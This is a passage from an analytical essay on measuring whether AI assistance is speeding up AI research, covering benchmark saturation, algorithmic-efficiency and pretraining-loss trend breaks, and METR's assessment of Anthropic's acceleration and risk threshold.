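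As models improve, fewer benchmarks are hard enough to measure them. A digest of the Mythos Preview system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes that most benchmarks were already too easy for the model, which made its score less certain. Few models had scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets was also weak. Anthropic's benchmarks have since become more saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in measuring public models.

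Saturation can bias the ratio in either direction. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to show further gains, which hides an acceleration. But in Epoch AI's formula, going from 98 to 99 percent counts for almost as much as going from 50 to 67 percent. If the answer key is wrong for the last few questions on a benchmark, or if a company has trained on similar questions, a tiny change in the score can produce a large, meaningless change in estimated capability.

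Benchmark designers may also make the trend look straighter than it is. They write tests that are difficult but not impossible for the best current models, and stop using tests that have become too easy. dprkay suggests that an index built from such tests may tend toward straight lines however the models' capabilities change. In that case, a real acceleration could look smaller on the index, or not appear at all.

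This is because capability has no natural unit. Physicists have independent reasons to say that two ten-degree intervals of temperature are equal, but two ten-point intervals on the ECI are equal only because of the formula. A different formula that ranks the models in the same order could make the more recent interval twice as large. It is therefore easier to show that a break exists than to measure its size, and even the evidence that it exists is convincing only if it holds up under reasonable changes to the formula. METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, is close to no break.

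### Tasks with clear answers

METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. AI companies have recently done much of their training on the same kind of task, because they can check a model's answers automatically. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) thinks it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex real-world work. Epoch AI had a similar worry about its own result, because the three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in mathematics and programming.

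This probably makes the measured acceleration larger than the acceleration in general ability, though nobody has a long enough record of models doing open-ended work to check. Research is partly open-ended. A model that can fix almost any bug may still be no better than last year's model at deciding which of ten experiments should get the compute. Anthropic could double its AECI slope while its models improved at that kind of judgment at the old rate.

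## Breaks in algorithmic efficiency and pretraining loss

Capability scores also rise when a company trains larger models. Algorithmic efficiency removes that effect because it measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A break in its growth can therefore be used to estimate the progress multiplier instead of the overall speedup, though, as before, the break may have other causes.

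### Comparing models of different dates and sizes

Analysts need each model's release date, capability score and training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The simplest method is to choose a capability level and find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. If reaching a score of 120 took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, 3 × 10^24 in 2024 and 10^24 in 2025, efficiency tripled each year.

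Few models perform close to any one level, so an estimate based on a single pair of models can be absurd. GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, came out about a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that if this rate continued for a full year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

Other analysts fit an equation to all the models at once. In its simplest form it is

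capability = a × log10(training compute) + b × years + constant

Here, a is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is the number of points that better algorithms add each year at the same compute. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 10^(b/a) per year. If a is 10 and b is 5, the factor is 3.2.

This equation treats all companies as having equally good algorithms on any given date, which is clearly false. One critic whom Epoch AI cites says this assumption could make an estimated growth rate up to 9 times too high.

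If research becomes twice as fast, b doubles from 5 to 10, and the yearly gain rises from 3.2 to 10. To recover the factor of 2, we have to compare logarithms:

progress multiplier = log(new yearly gain) / log(old yearly gain)

Going from a threefold to a ninefold gain per year is therefore a multiplier of 2, because one year at the new pace produces as much progress as two years at the old pace (3 × 3 = 9).

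A break of this size is hard to detect quickly. After six months, efficiency would have grown 1.7-fold at the old pace and 3-fold at the new one. An outsider whose estimate of a model's training compute is wrong by a factor of 2 couldn't tell the two paces apart.

### Estimates to date

Early estimates were modest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

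More recent estimates are mostly higher, but very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found gains of 16× to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's essay collects this and other estimates, including two from 2025 by Ho and colleagues and by Whitfill and colleagues, and adds its author's guess of 10× per year. The table's last column shows the yearly gain that would count as a doubling of each rate.

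| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty | Gain at twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) | 9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 (95%) | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2–50 (95%, across model families) | 36 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 400 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 100 |

Suppose a company announces that its efficiency grew ninefold in the past year. If its efficiency normally grows threefold a year, this is a multiplier of 2. If the normal growth is sixfold, the multiplier is only 1.2, and if it is tenfold, the company has slowed down slightly. Readers can infer almost nothing about AI assistance from the announcement without a baseline from the same company, measured in the same way.

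Combining estimates from different sources can create an apparent break. Going from the threefold gain of 2012–2023 to MIRI's 16- to 60-fold gain would imply a multiplier of 2.5 to 3.7 for 2023–2025, while researchers at leading companies estimated it at 1.1 to 1.2. Much of the difference must come from what each study measured. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while MIRI also counted gains from later training.

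MIRI also measured catch-up, meaning the decline in compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. A company can do this with little compute by training a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Such savings don't show that the best models are improving faster.

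### Innovations that save more at larger scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this. They trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

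Gundlach and colleagues also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch to Transformers, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

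The switch to Transformers explains much of the gap, because its benefit grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If these curves are extended to the large training runs of 2023, the switch reduces the compute needed 352-fold. A later change, training smaller models on more text, reduces it another 3.7-fold at that scale, and everything else reduces it only 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

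The exact total is unreliable because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude further. Even so, the result makes it harder to detect a break, because a company can find one good algorithm, stop doing research, and still measure rising efficiency for years by training larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Training compute across the series grows at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. The series' efficiency grows 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it does not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the series is always twice as efficient as they are.

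The same example can produce a false trend break. If training compute began to grow 17-fold a year, which is twice as fast in logarithms, the advantage over LSTMs would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 1.63-fold. Even if a company's researchers had discovered nothing, an analyst would report a progress multiplier of 2.

Better data is another large part of measured efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public algorithms and each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of roughly 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

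Better data may help large models less, and Patel and Han think the main value of new designs has been to make very large training runs possible. Their result still matters for the multiplier, because AI is suited to finding better data. They credit Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

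It is less clear how much compute researchers need to find an improvement that works at scale. Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. According to a reply on LessWrong, however, researchers first developed the three largest advances in the study at tiny scale. If the reply is right, a limited supply of chips holds back faster researchers less than it seems to.

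### Measuring every few months

AI companies can largely avoid the problem of scale, because they don't have to compare their models with an LSTM. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company would naturally measure its own progress. In 2025 it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 a better one with 3 × 10^25. The scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms shows how their performance improves with compute, so the company can use it to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the new model. If they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, efficiency has grown 3.3-fold.

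The old algorithms in this comparison already include the Transformer and every other earlier discovery. Those discoveries help more at larger scale, but they help both sides of the comparison equally, so the effect cancels out. Only the past year's discoveries can inflate the result, and only through the threefold growth in compute since 2025.

To remove that bias as well, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The uncorrected figure of 3.3 is about 30 percent too high on a log scale. Measuring progress every few months reduces the bias because compute grows less between measurements.

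Davidson asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a nearly fixed supply of compute. The progress multiplier also holds compute fixed, so the argument applies to it too. The bias matters even less for a trend break, because if it inflates the growth rate by 30 percent both before and after the break, the ratio of the two rates doesn't change.

The bias does affect the ratio if the growth rate of training compute changes. Suppose the company's research continues at the same pace but its compute grows ninefold in the next year instead of threefold. If the extra benefit from scale follows the same curve, the measured gain rises from 3.3 to 4.4, which looks like a multiplier of 1.24.

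Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly gains come from the uncorrected calculation, and asks AI companies to publish the data needed to judge how much scale matters. In the example above, those data would be the scaling curve of last year's algorithms and the performance of this year's algorithms at both budgets. Training the scaled-down model takes extra compute, but a company that wants to know whether its new methods work has good reason to do it.

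### Loss and perplexity

Companies have recently published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, which is the same kind of loss measured in the NanoGPT speedrun. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If it assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

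Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Loss doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own losses with the proposal.

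overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The other two columns follow from the definition. The last one gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

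OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.05 would take more than two years at the earlier rate and takes about four months at the later one.

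### Why this isn't a sevenfold multiplier

A company can lower its models' loss by finding better algorithms, but also by training a larger model for longer or on more text. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5 and had a loss 0.08 lower. AI assistants contributed little to this drop, which would have taken nearly four years at the average rate before the break.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was close to that of the much newer GPT-5.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

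So the earlier slope may be unusually low. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its technical problems and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation until someone offers a better one.

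A hypothetical laboratory shows how large this effect could be. Its researchers triple algorithmic efficiency every year, but for two years they can't get the new algorithms to work in large runs, so its models improve only because training compute triples each year. In the third year they fix the problem, apply all three years of algorithms at once for a 27-fold efficiency gain, and also use 10 times as much compute.

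The laboratory's effective compute grows 270-fold that year, compared with threefold in each earlier year. If every tripling lowers the loss by the same amount, the loss falls about five times as fast as before. But the researchers' speed hasn't changed, so the progress multiplier is 1.

OpenAI's numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Its loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76 that it had by November 2026. That is almost twice the fitted slope before the break, so part of the later rush could be delayed progress. AI could also have helped, since OpenAI's researchers gave Codex some credit for their recent pretraining insights.

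Equal drops in loss also get harder as the loss approaches its floor, and correcting for this moves the estimate in the opposite direction. The floor is above zero because no model can predict a programmer's every choice. Suppose it is 0.5 and a model starts at 0.87. A year's progress at the old rate removes 6 percent of the remaining distance, while a year at the new rate removes 42 percent. If each doubling of effective compute removes the same share of the remaining distance, the new rate needs about nine times as many doublings a year, not seven. Part of that increase in effective compute would come from larger training runs, and we can't tell how much would come from algorithms without knowing the size of those runs.

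### One company's code as a test

OpenAI's use of its own private code as the test text adds uncertainty. Critics have objected, according to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, that companies now train their models on more code, which would lower loss on code faster than loss on other text. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and other material. Losses on the different kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice of text barely affected how well loss predicted capability. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of those models' developers could train on OpenAI's private code or on code written in the same style.

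Mowshowitz raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11 percent higher loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart could hide real improvement in the years before the break and make the break look sharper than it was. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting the losses so they didn't depend on the tokenizer.

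The test text is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

### Progress that doesn't lower the loss

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, shows Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's. Loss falls over time at both companies, but OpenAI measures it on its own code, so the heights of the curves don't show whose models predict better. A change of slope within one company's curve is more informative than the gap between the two curves.

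Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica reports scores of 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. That 22-point difference is more than a year of progress at the industry's usual pace.

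Ivanov estimated how much AI progress is not explained by lower pretraining loss. Among the 19 models, a model released a year later than another with the same loss scored about 6.9 ECI points higher. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that pace came from something other than lower loss, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result may not apply to the leading companies' models, which are larger and get more reinforcement learning.

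This omission can make progress look slower or faster than it is. If a company's researchers use AI mainly to improve reinforcement learning, its models could improve much faster while its loss curve stays the same. If a company moves its best people from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, the loss falls faster even though total progress may not have changed.

The effect of a sevenfold faster drop in loss on overall AI progress therefore depends on how much pretraining was contributing before. If lower loss supplied half of OpenAI's capability gains before 2026, speeding up that half sevenfold would make overall progress 4 times as fast. If it supplied only a tenth, which is closer to Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast.

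The capability indices support the smaller effect. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a December 5 research note from METR on why OpenAI's loss breaks with its earlier trend while the ECI doesn't. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens, so two models with the same loss could score quite differently on tests that let them reason at length. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than it usually reviews its research.

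### Adding training compute to the chart

Cotra and Denain also discuss what further data would help to interpret the break. Training compute is clearly missing, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI's newer models lie on the old curve, the company achieved lower losses by using more compute. If they lie below it, their distance from the curve shows how much compute the new algorithms and data saved.

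A chart like that would turn the loss data into an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, but a single curve for 2023–2026 isn't enough to find a break in efficiency growth. OpenAI would also have to show when the savings appeared, ideally by training small models with the algorithms and data it had at several dates. If its pretraining researchers had made steady progress, as gw suspects, the savings would grow evenly across the two years when the published loss barely moved. If AI assistance had sped up their work, most of the savings would come from methods they found in late 2025 and 2026.

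## How much of a faster trend is due to AI, and when it would show

A trend break is evidence that a company's models are improving faster, but it doesn't identify the cause. To estimate the effect of AI assistance from a break, analysts need the attribution share, the fraction of the acceleration due to AI. Suppose a company improves its models at 1.9 times its old pace, an acceleration of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that acceleration, AI alone makes overall progress 1.72 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If AI accounts for 40 percent, the figure is 1.36. By Greenblatt's formulas, these two cases require researcher uplifts of 3.8 and 2.2.

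Faster research takes months to affect a model's scores, so a break in the trend that appears soon after a new AI tool is released probably has a cause that predates the tool.

### Other causes and how to test for them

Five other changes could make a company's models improve faster. Most of the records needed to check them are inside the company.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| More training compute | Did the compute in each training run grow faster than before? |
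| More experiment compute | Did researchers get more chips than the earlier growth would have given them? |
| Hiring | Did research staff grow faster, and did teams without new people speed up as well? |
| A new training method | How much does an older model gain from this method alone, and did AI help to find it? |
| Catching up with rivals | Did progress slow down once the company had taken the lead? |

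Training compute was an obvious possible cause of the faster trend when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Todd noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested it was about five times larger. A company that makes one unusually large model gets some of its future gains early and can't keep up the pace. An analyst needs compute figures for several models in a row to rule this out. METR had these figures. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave it data on training compute for each domain and metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

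Hiring is harder to dismiss, but it could hardly have caused the whole acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's research staff had grown to twice the size it would have reached on its earlier hiring trend. Even if doubling the staff helped as much as doubling everyone's speed, which it wouldn't, algorithms would improve 1.46 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.31 times as fast. That increase in overall progress is about a third of the acceleration METR measured.

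Catching up is easier than leading, because a company that is behind can copy methods others have shown to work. Anthropic was behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index until recently. But nostalgebraist observes that its models now lead the industry, and they have kept improving quickly since taking the lead, so copying probably doesn't explain the recent part of the trend.

A new training method is the hardest case. A company could retrain an older model with the new method and see how much it improves, but AI may have helped researchers find the method or get it working. Someone would have to review the project's history and estimate how long it would have taken without AI, and that estimate would have all the problems that surveys have.

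### METR's judgment on Anthropic

Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR thinks that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The 80 percent figure is a subjective and very uncertain estimate.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. In one interview Brinsa describes, a researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. In another, the interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams.

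Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for choosing 80 percent, among other material. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

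The public part of the case leaves a puzzle about why the slope stayed steady if AI's share of the speedup grew. Anthropic's index score rose by about 15 points a year before the break and about 29 afterward, an increase of 14. If AI supplied a fifth of that increase in late 2025 and four fifths by October 2026, its contribution rose from about 3 points a year to 11. For the slope to have stayed at 29, the contribution from other causes must have fallen from 11 points a year to 3 over the same period.

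Gains from a new training method could have run out just as better AI tools arrived. A simpler explanation is that the slope wasn't constant. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. If so, AI's contribution could have grown without an equal decline in anything else. METR's chart has too few models to tell these possibilities apart.

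### Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models. Tadepalli points to a different input, the compute researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and some of the acceleration is then due to the chips.

The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. Suppose a laboratory has stopped at 1,000 chips because one more would cost more than the extra research is worth. AI then doubles what its researchers can do. There are now twice as many ideas to test per chip, so more chips are worth buying. If chips still cost the same, the laboratory should keep buying until it has 2,000, which restores the original ratio of labor to chips.

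Both inputs have doubled, so algorithms improve twice as fast. The extra labor multiplies the pace by 1.46 and the extra chips by 1.37. On a log scale, AI gets 55 percent of the credit and compute gets 45 percent, whatever the size of the uplift. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that this split of METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute, leaving 20 percent for other causes.

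Tadepalli considers several ways in which AI's share could be higher:

- Extra chips may get more expensive. Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and from customers. But for AI to account for 80 percent, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold every time experiment compute doubled. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays under 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.
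- Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips. To reach 80 percent this way, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a decision that AI companies think about constantly.
- Labor may matter more than the formula assumes. A split of 90 to 10 would restore most of METR's figure, but AI companies seem to spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a labor exponent below 0.55.

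These replies are good arguments against an AI share of 80 percent. The claim that AI's share is below half is weaker, because it requires nearly the full adjustment. The next table shows how AI's share depends on how far experiment compute has risen above its earlier trend. It assumes that AI and extra experiment compute together explain 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, and so make algorithms improve 2.08 times as fast.

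| Experiment compute, relative to its old path | Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 60% |
| 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 51% |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 44% |

Tadepalli can be right about the half only if Anthropic's researchers had more than 1.8 times as much experiment compute by 2026 as the company's earlier growth would have given them. That is a lot of extra compute for a company that was also training larger models and serving many more customers. It is possible, though, and one person METR interviewed said that code no longer held them back but ideas and compute did.

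METR's public statements don't settle the question. According to Barlark's summary, METR's only other statement about experiment compute was that it expected no significant bottleneck from it over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply add more compute.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to hold the number of chips fixed. If AI tools had never existed, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips, so their effect is also indirectly due to AI. Tadepalli suspects that METR counted it that way, which is reasonable for estimating how much slower Anthropic would be if it had never had AI tools. But the progress multiplier measures how much slower Anthropic would be with the same chips and no AI, so Tadepalli's accounting is the right one for it. Ignoring the extra chips would make the multiplier too high, by up to 40 percent in this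 table.

Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its compute and has released a snapshot. The same figures going back to 2024 could show whether experiment compute rose above its earlier trend, which a snapshot can't. Chips that run experiments would have to be counted separately from chips that run AI agents. Agents do research labor, so counting their chips as experiment compute would understate AI's contribution.

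### Nostalgebraist's argument about reasoning models

Progress across the industry sped up in a similar way before AI agents were much use to researchers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies began making reasoning models and putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Nobody proposed that coding agents had caused them.

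nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later break should have a different explanation. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research on top of the gain from reasoning models, the industry's best models should have sped up twice and would now be improving about four times as fast as they once did. Instead, OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025, once each. Anthropic had been slightly faster than OpenAI before either break and is slightly faster again now that both have had theirs. That is what we would expect if the same training method had multiplied both companies' pace by the same amount, at different times.

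This is a strong argument about how the acceleration began, and it fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. It has some difficulties as an explanation of the whole year. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The gains may have come only when Anthropic did reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, but that explanation needs evidence that the increase happened in the second half of 2025. METR had data on reinforcement learning, including the compute used for it, and still attributed most of the recent pace to AI.

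OpenAI offers a partial test because its researchers also use agents heavily. If agents are the main cause at Anthropic, progress in OpenAI's models should have sped up a second time. METR found in November that OpenAI's pretraining loss breaks with its earlier trend. OpenAI's scores on the capability index, however, show no such break. This counts in favor of nostalgebraist's view, but it could also mean that OpenAI's researchers benefit less from their agents than Anthropic's do, or that most of their gains have so far gone into pretraining and haven't yet reached the scores.

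The two explanations also imply different future trends. OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after its break, so if Anthropic's break has the same cause, its pace should stay at about 29 points a year. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as the tools improve, unless good ideas become harder to find just as quickly. Another year of models would make it much easier to tell which explanation is right.

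### From a new tool to a public score

Suppose a much better AI tool arrives at Ana's laboratory on January 1. Her colleagues need time to learn what it is good for. Once they work faster, they have to find and test improvements, and the laboratory has to train a model that includes them. Staff use the new model internally while others check it for safety. The laboratory then releases the model, and outsiders run their benchmarks on it.

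The table gives an illustrative schedule. Most of its numbers are invented, but four months of training is realistic. According to gw, outside estimates for the largest training runs are usually three to four months.

| Stage | Months | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 2 | March 1 |
| Research | 3 | June 1 |
| Training | 4 | October 1 |
| Internal use and safety checks | 2 | December 1 |
| Release and scoring | 1 | January 1 |

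Suppose a laboratory's research used to add 1 point a month on a capability index, and from March 1 it adds 2. If the first model to benefit gets its public score the following January, the laboratory will have worked at twice its old pace for ten months before any public score shows the speedup.

Even that model scores only 3 points above the old trend, because it contains only the research finished by June 1, three months after the pace doubled. An outsider could easily attribute this to measurement error or a lucky training run. If the laboratory makes a new model every six months, the next one, in July of the second year, contains nine months of faster research and scores 9 points above the trend. Most outsiders would be convinced only then, 16 months after the doubling.

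Real delays vary, and some gains arrive sooner because researchers can add better training data or a better reinforcement learning method late in the process. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, the delay from an early version of Mythos Preview was only ten weeks, though dprkay expects the true delay to be reasonably long. The delay is much longer when a laboratory holds models back, and if it never releases them, outsiders never see their scores.

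### Dating models by when staff got them

METR avoided part of the delay by dating unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. In the illustrative schedule, this moves the first sign earlier, from January to October.

An unreleased model has no release date, so METR needed another date to place it on a chart. The day staff get access is a sensible choice because the model can start speeding up research then, and because it doesn't depend on when the company wants to launch a product. But mixing the two kinds of date can make the recent slope look steeper than it is. If a chart shows public models at their release and unreleased ones two months earlier in their lives, the unreleased ones appear almost 5 points too high at a pace of 29 points a year.

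The delay also affects which tools an estimate describes. If training took four months, a model that Anthropic's staff received in October 2026 contains research from about June and earlier. METR's estimate of 1.9 therefore mostly reflects the AI tools researchers had in the first half of 2026. The staff polls that gave an average of 12 were about the best internal model in October, and any effect of that model on Anthropic's research had barely begun to show in the scores.

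### Could Mythos have caused the break?

In April, Anthropic made a similar argument about timing. The slope of its index had changed before Mythos Preview was available, so Mythos Preview couldn't have caused the change. That argument is correct, and the delays strengthen it.

But earlier models could have contributed. Comparing dates can rule out one model at a time as the cause of an acceleration, and it will nearly always rule out the newest, because no model can speed up the research that produced it. If a company only asks whether its latest model caused the latest acceleration, it will keep answering no even while each model speeds up work on the next.

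The break appears with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. On the illustrative schedule, that model would contain research finished by about May, so any AI speedup behind it would have come from earlier models. That spring, Anthropic's researchers were using tools from the same period as those that slowed down the developers in METR's first trial. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff reported getting 50 percent more done. Taken at face value as a researcher uplift, that would make overall progress 17 percent faster, about a fifth of the increase needed to explain a pace of 1.9.

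In the Redwood Research essay replying to the April system card, Greenblatt guessed an uplift of 1.55 for that month, which leads to almost the same answer as the August survey. AI assistance was therefore probably a minor cause of the break at first. This agrees with both METR and nostalgebraist, but leaves open how much AI has contributed since.

### The August risk report

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic described a large research speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests of research tasks were becoming too easy to show further improvement.

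In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated the figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the scores of released models do. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

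METR has a point. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 is meaningless, and the chance of being above 2 is close to even in either case. A reader of the public report would not have known the estimate was so close to 2. But Anthropic described its central estimate accurately, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for a doubling of progress.

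The review came out on November 5, almost four months after the date it assessed. METR (2026) had advised Anthropic in May to report more leading indicators. The August report included at least one, though in the non-public version.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expects from future models.

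Anthropic's policy allows that, because the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling. The threshold is therefore crossed by the company's own declaration, but whether anyone has observed a doubling depends on how strictly one reads the two conditions.

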